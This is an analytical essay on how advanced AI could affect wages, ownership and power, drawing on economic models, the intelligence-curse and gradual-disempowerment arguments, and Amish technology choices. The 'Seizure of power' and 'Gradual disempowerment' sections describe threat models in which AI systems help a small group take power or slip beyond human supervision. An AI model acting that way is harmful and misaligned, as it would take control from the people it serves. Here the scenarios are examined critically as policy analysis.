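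The floor is also lower than it may sound, because it is set at wages from before any automation, and machines have already raised today's wages above that level. In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. The two-task economy shows why. Suppose there are 39,600 units of compute but no AI system can yet do task 2. All 100 workers do it, output is about 1,990, and each worker earns 9.95. When researchers find a way to automate task 2, output rises to 10,000 and the wage falls to 1. Consistent with Proposition 6, that is still twice the wage from before AI, but it is only about a tenth of what workers earned just before task 2 was automated.

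Restrepo recognises this danger. He finds that if compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms, it arrives in jumps, and each jump can cut some people's pay. His policy concern is helping workers share that risk.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar fall in wages in a different model, where machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. They also calculate that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, though society gives up a growing share of output. In the two-task economy, workers with votes would have a strong reason to ban AI from task 2. The ban would keep their wages almost ten times higher, but society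 would produce only a fifth of what it could. People with no objection to AI itself could therefore still support laws against using it, to protect their incomes.

This argument depends on AI eventually being able to do all the essential work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also models the case where some essential tasks still need human thought. Workers then move into those tasks and earn well because their labor is scarce, but the economy grows less. Workers without property could be better off if the technology stops just short of AGI.

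Gains could also be too small to share during the transition. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI, discusses an AI system that costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces. Firms would lay people off, but output would hardly grow, so there would be little money to compensate them. The interview treats this as possible but unlikely, since a system able to replace one whole profession could probably replace others and would keep getting cheaper. A slow version of this happened from about 1920 to 1940, when American telephone companies automated their operators' jobs and many operators ended up in worse-paid work.

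### Land and energy

The examples so far have used only people and compute. Restrepo concedes that the argument about the no-AI zone fails if production also needs another scarce input, because the zone then has to compete with the AI economy for it. People who want to farm without AI still need fields, and companies building data centres or solar plants might pay more for the land.

A second example has only labour and land, with 100 units of each. Output is the square root of their product. Output is then 100, and the wage and the rent on a unit of land are both 0.5. Then AI arrives that can do the work of 9,900 more people, while the amount of land stays the same.

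| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rent for one unit of land | 0.5 | 5 |
| Income of a worker without land | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Income of a worker who owns one unit | 1 | 5.05 |
| All wages and rents together | 100 | 505 |

Output rises tenfold and the wage falls by 90%. Each worker has a hundredth as much land, so an extra worker adds much less output.

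Leaving does not help a worker without land. Someone who rents a plot and farms it without AI must pay the new rent of 5 a unit. The best choice is a plot of 0.01 units, which yields 0.1 and costs 0.05. That leaves 0.05, the same as the wage they would earn by staying. The option to leave no longer keeps workers' incomes above a floor, because rent has risen from 0.5 to 5 a unit.

A landowner can refuse AI without losing income, since working their own unit by hand would yield 1, the same as before AI. They would do better to keep 0.01 units and lease out the rest, which would give them an income of 5.05. This arithmetic underlies Tegmark's libertarian utopia, where people with land to lease can live well in a human-only zone. In this economy, AI makes avoidance affordable for landowners, but avoiding AI doesn't lift anyone else out of poverty.

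Land earns half of all income in this example, far more than in a modern economy. If it earned a tenth, the same increase in labour would cut the wage by about 37%. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which a fixed resource, such as minerals, also earns 10% of income and automation advances steadily without ever reaching every task. Wages still peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce.

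*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an article for Epoch AI, takes the objection to its extreme. If owners can use land either to grow food or to power AI systems, enough AI systems could make food too expensive for people who live on wages. In the past, starvation eventually made labour scarcer, which stopped wages from falling further. AI systems that replace workers remove this limit because they need electricity, not food. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

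These odds are a personal judgement rather than a result of the equations, and they concern only wages. Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Amodei expects comparative advantage to protect workers for some time. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade when each specializes in the work it gives up least by doing, even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how much the weaker party earns. In the example above, the worker without land has a job, and trading with the AI economy is still the worker's best option, but the job pays only 0.05.

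### Restrepo's replies

One of Restrepo's two replies to the problem of scarce resources is that AI also expands the supply of things like land and energy. In the land example, workers would get their old wage back if usable land grew a hundredfold, to match the growth in labour. Energy supply can grow a good deal. Vertical farms and cheap desalination could add some usable land, but land near jobs and relatives is harder to expand.

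Better technology could have the same effect without any new land. If AI research made all production ten times more efficient, the wage in the example would return to 0.5. Korinek and Suh find that automated research can raise wages along with every other kind of income, even after machines can do all the work. Barnett agrees that this could last for many years, but not forever, because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For people alive now, it matters more which effect is stronger over the next few decades. Korinek and Suh think both are likely to matter, but they do not have a model that fully combines them.

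Rents may not rise everywhere, either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models households that buy a cheap automated good, such as AI services, and a good in fixed supply, such as land. Rent goes up only if households spend less in total on the automated good as its price falls, because that frees money to bid for land. If they buy so much more of it that their total spending on it holds steady or rises, rents stay flat or fall. The model leaves out the competition for sites between farms and data centres that drives rents in the land example, and both effects could operate in a real city.

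Restrepo also replies that wages and the returns to land still rise in total. In the land example, they go from 100 to 505 even without counting any income from AI. He concludes that AI cannot make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of people as a group, but a tenant who owns only labour can still end up worse off. If the 100 workers each owned a unit of land, all of them would be five times richer. If a few families owned all of it, the total would be the same, but everyone else would be ten times poorer.

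### What people without property can still sell

Growth could also reach people who own nothing, because customers may want a human to do the job and the supply of humans does not grow with compute. The *What remains scarce after AGI* interview calls this part of the economy the relational sector. A doctor's paperwork and diagnosis could be fully automated, but patients might still pay for a person to explain the result and comfort them.

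In an experiment described in the interview, people spent real money on an art print, and they valued a unique one by a person much more highly than a unique one by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist. This is a single experiment about art, and people may buy art for different reasons than they see a doctor. According to the interview, nobody has the data to tell how much of the economy works the way the print sales did.

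Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if the alternative were good enough. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman one were available at any hour and knew them perfectly, or would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". His examples are more persuasive for work valued for its result than for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues point out, human effort is part of what the audience pays to see.

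If many customers avoid AI and insist on human workers, they help to pay human wages. Korinek and Suh model this with "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which society keeps for people although machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible. Proponents of the growth view usually treat refusing AI as a loss to the person who refuses, but other people's refusals could be the main source of income for someone with no land or shares.

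Trammell expects most spending to go to automated goods. He imagines a Mongolian long ago who predicts that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and tents they want, and will then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. AI would probably invent still more. Trammell adds that the outcome is uncertain.

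People who own nothing and cannot earn money by keeping others company would then depend on transfers. Amodei suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Restrepo mentions such an income and also treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. After AI arrives in the land economy, restoring the old wage of all 100 workers would cost 45 out of an output of 1,000, or 9% of the rent that landowners collect. Growth makes that payment easy to afford, but Restrepo's model does not determine whether the owners would agree to it or whether anyone could make them pay.

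## The case that ownership and power decide

People who think that ownership decides the outcome doubt that owners would give up even a small part of their gains once they no longer needed anyone's work. Their argument has four steps:

1. States and firms have served ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and consent.
2. AI that can do the work weakens those needs.
3. Whoever controls the AI can then keep the gains, or give some away on terms they choose.
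4. The outcome therefore depends on who holds power before the need has gone.

The argument applies even to rulers who care about their people. A minister may build schools out of concern for children and also because educated adults pay more tax. If education stops raising tax revenue, schools have to compete for money with projects that still do. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a harsher "thin veneer" view, in which people's rights depend on their ability to strike, stop buying or revolt.

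### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) come close to the harsher view in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and large companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten these institutions' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have offered programmers free meals and laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them away. Companies have no such reason to offer perks to workers whom software can replace.

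Drago and Laine's main comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or minerals instead of taxing what citizens earn. Such a government needs roads to export its resources, but better schools won't raise its income. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The idea that resource wealth tends to leave countries worse off is called the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it could do the jobs an oil state still needs people for, such as pumping oil and guarding its rulers, and because those rulers know that oil will run out, whereas AI would not.

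They also respond to the hope that customers will keep paying for human company. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but nobody would pay for one if the parents have no income and the state gains nothing from funding schools. Owners wouldn't need ordinary people as customers either, because they could spend their money on colonising Mars or protecting themselves, and buy energy, land and robots from one another. This is sound economics, since demand can come from anyone with money. But owners might still spend something on everyone else, especially if growth made feeding people a trivial expense.

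### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a selfish elite, and even if every AI system did what its users asked. People now steer all three deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because all three need people to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

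In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of output and workers' pay about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work and chose suppliers and investments, more production could serve the needs of AI-run businesses. A firm that kept these decisions with humans would fall behind faster rivals.

Culture, too, has always depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would remove that limit. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could replace these people and help a government stop a protest before it grows.

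Fixing one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they come to depend on the state at the same time as it stops needing their taxes. The payments solve the economic problem only as long as the state acts in citizens' interests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, which is compatible with abundance, people stay rich or become richer while their influence shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

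Much depends on whether owners can still supervise the systems that act for them. If an AI system buys chips for a pension fund and the profits go to pensioners, people still benefit and could change the fund's instructions. Kulveit and colleagues expect supervision to fail because AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow. That is plausible for financial trading but less obvious for a decision to close a hospital, which people can judge by its results.

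### Seizure of power

The fastest way for power to become concentrated is a deliberate grab for it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A group trying to take over a country has always needed many other people to cooperate, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only a few people, the group would need far less help.

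Amodei shares this fear in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns against leaving too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. The companies lack a state's legitimacy, but they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. His first remedy is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. That might restrain the government he fears most, but it would also leave more of the world's AI with American companies such as Anthropic.

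Amodei thinks great wealth could have a similar effect without a coup. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output, equivalent to some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. He imagines AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year, with a combined value of $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions. He believes democracy ultimately relies on the economy needing the population, and that a few very rich people could control policy if that need disappeared. He already sees technology companies reluctant to criticise the American government, while the government opposes regulating AI.

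The versions of this argument call for different remedies. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would address one version well and another poorly.

| | How power shifts | Who holds it afterwards | Would shares for everyone prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence curse | States and firms stop gaining from investing in people | Owners of AI and the governments that tax them | Largely, if courts still protect small owners |
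| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions hand over work and decisions step by step | Possibly no human group | Partly; people would have money but might not direct the economy |
| Seizure of power | AI replaces people who might refuse orders | A small group | No; the group could cancel the shares |

### Automation breakaway and the time left to bargain

People can demand a share of the gains while others still need something from them, such as their savings. Data centres and robots require investment, and some of the money comes from what workers save from their wages, for instance in pension funds. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings.

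In the model, AI is "artificial labour", which works like a person but can be owned and multiplied like a machine. The breakaway surplus is the savings from machine and AI income, minus the minimum investment needed to maintain the whole system and keep automation advancing. Breakaway occurs once this surplus is no longer negative.

In the example below, people save 40% of income from machines and AI but only 10% of wages. The amounts are invented.

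| | Before breakaway | After, with lower wages | After, with higher wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Income from machines and AI | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Savings from wages | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Savings from machines and AI | 16 | 28 | 34 |
| Investment needed | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Breakaway surplus | −4 | 4 | 4 |

At first, automation would fall 4 short of paying for itself without the savings from wages. In both later cases it can pay for itself, although wages still make up more than 40% of output. Breakaway can therefore come long before AI does all the work, and it can come while pay is rising.

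In the model, more AI lowers total wages if it replaces people easily enough, and otherwise raises them. The threshold is an elasticity of substitution equal to one divided by the share of output that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If that share is 30%, the threshold is about 3.3. AI passes it if employers increase the ratio of AI to human work by more than 3.3% when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work.

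Automation can even move towards breakaway while making society poorer. If an employer automates a task that AI does worse than people, output falls. But income also shifts from wages to the owners of AI, and their extra savings may more than cover the lost output and the cost of automating more tasks.

Edhan and Hellman give no date for breakaway and do not discuss bargaining, but their model implies that breakaway would make one of workers' possible threats much weaker. Until then, workers could in principle refuse to let their pension funds invest in automation unless companies shared the gains. Workers whose pay was still rising might not notice that they had lost this leverage. Investors might also start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings were still worth having. In the model, this can be their best choice if outside money costs them more to use than their own.

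This loss is easy to exaggerate, because millions of savers rarely act together and workers could still strike. In Edhan and Hellman's account of jobs, an employer needs a person until AI can do every core task in the job. If each job has five core tasks drawn at random from all tasks, 41% of jobs still need a person when AI can do 90% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁵), but only 5% do when it can do 99%. The power to strike could therefore look secure for years and then disappear quickly. Pay in the remaining jobs could rise even as total wages collapsed, which would give the workers still needed a reason to bargain only for themselves.

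So a strong bargaining position is most useful when people turn it into something that lasts. They could buy shares, as the narrator's father did in *Manna*, and go on receiving income after breakaway. Or they could seek legal rights. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* calls for laws requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it. Courts and governments would still have to be willing to protect those shares or rights later.

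### Plenty on the owners' terms, or withdrawal

Concentrated ownership could still lead to broad abundance. Mechanize's *Life after work* points to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 with a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. It argues that after full automation, everyone could live like a Qatari citizen, with AI systems and robots doing the migrants' work. Mechanize is a company that aims to automate work, so it has an interest in people accepting this argument.

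Qatar shows that a government can be generous to citizens whose work it hardly needs, but the migrants who do most of the work can't get most of the benefits because they aren't citizens. If a few companies or countries owned the AI, they could likewise decide who benefits. Amodei tells billionaires that supporting a well-designed tax is in their own interest because they will otherwise get a bad one "designed by a mob", but that argument works only as long as they have reason to fear the mob.

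People who live on payments they can't enforce may also want less to do with the system that pays them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or control over their lives. One mechanism is reactance, the urge to recover a threatened freedom, which could affect well-fed people too. A household might accept a monthly payment and still keep a vegetable garden and a human doctor in case the payer changes the terms.

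Refusal gives people leverage only while owners need them. When workers walk out or customers boycott a company that needs them, the company loses money and has a reason to negotiate. Once it no longer needs them, it loses nothing when they leave and has no reason to offer better terms. It might even welcome their departure, unless they wanted land. Powerful owners could deny Restrepo's no-AI zone the land it needs.

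### Norway and the other oil states

The usual counterexample to the intelligence curse is Norway. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the best off in the world. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Drago and Laine see this as a reason to act early, and worry that few countries are as well governed as Norway was.

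Norway also shows a problem with their proposed warning sign. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when government revenue starts to look like that of resource-rich states. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. Because these shares are nearly the same, a government can't use them to tell which country it is coming to resemble.

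Autocracies also differ widely in how they use resource wealth. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The Intelligence Curse replies that such rulers can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt much less threatening. If that is right, AI would remove the pressure that led Oman's rulers to share the wealth.

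The economist Krugman calls the resource curse familiar but controversial. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that its political form may exist only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, but they also needed millions of workers in other industries, so their history fits Drago and Laine's mechanism. A closer test would be a democracy that came to need almost none of its workers, which has not yet happened in any country.

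### Votes, rival companies and open models

Voters could tax the owners of AI even if the voters did no work. Rich democracies already pay pensions to millions of retired people, who produce little for sale but vote in large numbers. This is good evidence against the claim that states help only people who make them money. But pensioners also have the support of workers, because workers have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. A population whose work nobody needed could rely only on its votes and the owners' goodwill.

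Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less, as politicians come to depend on AI advice that few people can check, and as rich companies shape policy and public opinion. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals. But a data centre is hard to move once built, so the government of the country it is in has some power over its owner. Countries without data centres or AI companies have much less to tax.

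Competition between AI companies gives customers another kind of protection. A company that raised its prices or imposed harsh terms would lose business, and the leading chatbots' shares of web visits have shifted quickly. Rivals of similar strength would also make it harder for one company to seize power. But competition doesn't protect workers such as translators, because ten companies can undercut them as thoroughly as one can. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, so it reduces the danger of a coup while speeding up gradual disempowerment.

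Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the owners' position further. In late 2026, the best ones are only months behind the leading closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. A hospital that lost access to a closed model could soon run an open one that is nearly as good, and no company could take that model away. Jedlička counts the choice between open and closed release among the early decisions that may shape who controls AI for a long time.

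Users of a free model still have to pay for computing power, so a cooperative might run a few copies on its own machines while a large company ran millions. This gap matters more if AI speeds up its own development. Amodei fears that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and pull steadily further ahead, so a lead of a few months might be enough to secure a lasting advantage. Developers could also stop publishing their best models, or governments could forbid them to publish, as the United States does in the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario.

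### How people might respond

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as too passive. The many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, but Jedlička expects other loops to slow it down. People act on what they believe is happening, so fear of AI could change its course even if the fear is unfounded, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and other opponents have tried to spoil the data that developers use for training. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines two centuries ago.

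Jedlička doubts that people everywhere will lose power in the same way or at the same speed, because countries would respond differently. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, and China's government can control both the use of AI and what people say about it.

The charge of neglect is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that economic pressure would also distort the politics and culture through which people might resist, and that a state with advanced AI could suppress unrest. But they say little about unions or movements that might act before such a state existed. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power.

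He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. It could come before the technology arrives, while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes. For people who think power decides the outcome, this is the most hopeful possibility in his paper, because a movement that waited for mass unemployment might have little left to bargain with. But an early movement would have to act on forecasts and could choose the wrong target. Amodei already considers the public backlash unfocused, because it is more about the water data centres use than about who will control them.

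## The case for using AI selectively or not at all

People who defend selective use argue that someone can understand AI well and still decide to keep it out of part or all of their life. They are replying to Amodei, who calls the public backlash against AI unfocused and hopes that a better understanding of science will lead fewer people to turn AI down. Both of his views imply that refusal is largely a mistake.

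Some evidence supports people who refuse to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. Teaching people how chatbots work might therefore put some of them off. But this finding is an average, and doesn't show that a typical refuser has thought the matter through. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 222 of 373 non-users said that they preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. The other 151 had never heard of chatbots or couldn't use them. The 222 include people who are merely uninterested, so the number who object to AI could be much smaller.

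### Grounds for refusal

People refuse AI for different reasons, and a change that satisfies one person may leave another unmoved.

| Ground | Example | What might meet the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A patient won't describe symptoms to a chatbot that keeps records | A system that runs on the patient's own device |
| Loss of skill | A programmer writes code by hand to stay good at it | Using AI only for work the programmer doesn't need to master |
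| Dependence on a supplier | A small firm won't run its accounts through an AI company that could raise prices | An open model on the firm's own computers |
| Harm to others | A scientist avoids AI because data centres use so much energy | Cleaner electricity |
| The worth of human work and contact | A family wants a person to look after a grandparent | Probably nothing, however good the machine |
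| How companies build and govern AI | An artist takes pictures offline so that nobody can train a model on them | Consent and payment, or effective regulation |

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not using AI tools. Twenty-five answers cited damage to the environment, 24 cited the conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models, and 13 expressed general mistrust. Only five said that a professional should not program this way, and two said that AI would erode programming skill across the field. These numbers are small, and because they cover only ethical reasons, they probably miss people who want to keep up their own skills. But about two-thirds of the answers concerned the environment or the AI industry, and teaching people to use the tools would not address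 those concerns.

The reasons for limiting or avoiding AI also differ in whether one person's refusal achieves anything. A programmer who writes code by hand keeps the skill even if every colleague uses AI. A scientist who gives up chatbots to save energy makes no measurable difference unless many others do the same, so people with this kind of objection have a reason to organise.

Some people want to stop companies from building certain AI systems. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI, which calls for halting AGI development until effective regulation is in place. Rehman sees AI's potential, and a member could support the group's demand while still using today's chatbots.

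The queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) protest by refusing to use generative AI or by removing their art from searchable platforms. The study describes this as a way to regain control and resist together. Removing art can cost artists sales, because it hides the work from buyers as well as AI companies. Other opponents sue over copyright or march against data centres. The artists' concerns differ from Rehman's, so a treaty on AGI would do little for them, and paying them would not reassure Rehman.

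### How Amish churches judge a technology

The best-known example of selective refusal is the Amish, a Christian group that emerged in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s and now lives in North America. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* put their number at more than 300,000 in 2015. They have no national leadership. About 2,600 churches each make their own rules, according to Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), so hardly any statement about Amish use of technology is true of all of them.

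*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* draws on Ems's three years of fieldwork and interviews with about 30 Amish leaders. Ems found that they care little about how a device works and a great deal about what it would do to their community. They do not reject technology as such, but they worry about anything that lets people manage without their neighbours.

The process usually starts with watching other people. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, says in an interview quoted by UnHerd that the Amish treat everyone else as an experiment and look at how a new device affects their neighbours before deciding whether they want it.

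Amish communities often let a member try a new technology before deciding whether to allow it. Kevin Kelly, who visited several communities, describes a typical case in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. A member who loves gadgets asks the bishop for permission to use one, and the bishop agrees on condition that the member will give it up if it turns out to hurt others. Family and neighbours then watch what happens. The elders ruled against credit cards after a trial like this, in which some farmers overspent and their relatives had to help them out of debt. In other cases a member starts without asking, such as a man who is tired of his axe and switches to a chainsaw, and the church discusses it later.

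Each church makes its formal decision twice a year, before communion, when it reviews its rules, known as the Ordnung. A church has roughly 16 to 20 households. Accounts differ on who decides. The scholar Donald Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that members experiment and leaders then rule on the result. Nolt writes that bishops can slow or overlook a change but cannot decide for the church, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Both could be true of different churches, and a respected bishop may be able to influence the decision without giving orders.

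The Amish often limit a technology rather than fully accept or reject it. Many may ride in a car but not own one, so they have to ask someone else to drive them each time. The rules also vary by place, and are strictest in schools, followed by homes, then barns and workshops. A builder may use tools on a distant site that the church would not allow in a workshop at home.

### The telephone

In the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones on party lines, which several farms shared. In one Amish man's account, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, two women were gossiping about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard everything. The quarrel reached the church, and the ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Households gave up their phones in 1910.

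Some members refused, and about a fifth left the Amish church around that time, though the telephone may not have been the main reason. Those who left put more weight on a dispute over shunning, the practice of avoiding former members, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* also explains the split that way.

The Amish church never gave up telephones completely. Families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could call a doctor but would not stand and chat for an hour. Some shops still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands by the phone.

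Mobile phones reopened the question in the early 1990s, when builders began using them on sites that had no landlines. Many churches might have accepted them if they hadn't gained texting, cameras and the internet. In one settlement that Ems studied, about 100 building crews left for work every day and needed a way to call home. The community adopted the black-box phone, an ordinary landline handset attached to a box that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. It only makes calls. It is too bulky to hide in a pocket, and the crew shares it, so everyone can hear who is talking.

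### Electricity

Most Amish churches object to the public power line more than to electricity. Nolt explains that a socket in every room leaves a family ready to plug in anything, so they have partly decided to accept the next appliance before considering it. The Amish prefer to choose an appliance first and then find a way to power it, such as a battery for a clock or propane for a refrigerator.

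In many Amish workshops, a diesel engine compresses air, and pipes carry it to saws, sanders and drills. Using compressed air limits what people can do with the power. One minister told Wetmore, whose research the website Peaceful Societies summarises, that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television on it. An inverter, which turns battery power into ordinary household current, is riskier because it can run a television in the house as well as a cash register in the shop.

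Under this arrangement, people don't have to resist temptation every evening. "If I had a TV, I'd watch it," an Amish man told Kelly. But the limits shift over time. Families use solar power mainly for chores such as pumping water, and Kelly expects it to spread slowly into the house.

### AI in Amish country

Some Amish businesses now use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports estimates by the historian Marcus Yoder, who thinks that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, have internet access and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people.

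The users German interviewed mostly limit AI to work. In Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, explains that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no access to one at home. But his cousin Daniel, a minister, used ChatGPT to write a Valentine to his wife. She noticed that it didn't sound like him and was touched anyway.

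John's brother Lewis needed to research a digging machine when he had no computer nearby. His church bans smartphones, so he called ChatGPT's phone number and talked to it on his flip phone, which the church had already approved. Rules about hardware worked well when a television was a box in the living room, but they will work less well for a service that people can reach with an ordinary phone call.

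A related worry is whether neighbours can still see what anyone is trying out. Nolt quotes an Amish businessman who told young people in 2014 that an internet phone makes choices private, so the community can no longer help anyone make them. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* reports that the psychologist Charles Jantzi suspects social media will eventually undermine Amish values, while Ems is more hopeful. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it, and takes this as evidence of flexibility. It could also be an early sign that churches are losing control.

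### Amistics

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. Brian Boyd applies the idea to AI in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. Every culture makes such choices, but most make them without noticing. Boyd thinks people should first decide how they want to live, then ask which uses of AI would help, and give up the others even when they are attractive.

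He thinks neither individuals nor humanity as a whole can do this well. A single family that refuses smartphones has to answer a child who says everybody else has one. If ten families at the same school refuse together, the child's friends don't have one either. At the other extreme, companies that claim to act for all of humanity still decide which options people get to choose from.

Boyd's example is a project by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which asked 500 people about their values to teach ChatGPT to give wiser answers. In one demonstration, a parent says their son refuses to take Ritalin and is bored at school. The chatbot asks what a good school day would look like for him. Boyd considers the project the best of its kind, but he might tell another father to take the boy out of that school, and he doubts that OpenAI would ever let the system say that. He would prefer several AI systems,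 each drawing on one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism.

Many people don't belong to a group that could make decisions like this. Parents in a city school district, for example, disagree about what school is for. Boyd admits the problem and proposes rebuilding local communities and leaving more decisions to them, which could take generations. A local community also couldn't bring about everything he wants, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that select and kill people.

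Kelly says people outside Amish country are good at trying new things and can give them up individually, but he has seen no sign of them giving something up as a group and helping each other manage without it.

### Is AI inevitable?

In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026) argues against technological determinism, the idea that a technology arrives and society then has to adapt. If AI were going to spread through every part of life whatever people did, choosing to use it selectively or not at all would be pointless. Devlin is a professor of AI and society at King's College London and describes herself as a technology optimist, up to a point. She argues that determinism hides the people who made the decisions. A company chose to put an AI summary at the top of search results, and it could choose to remove it.

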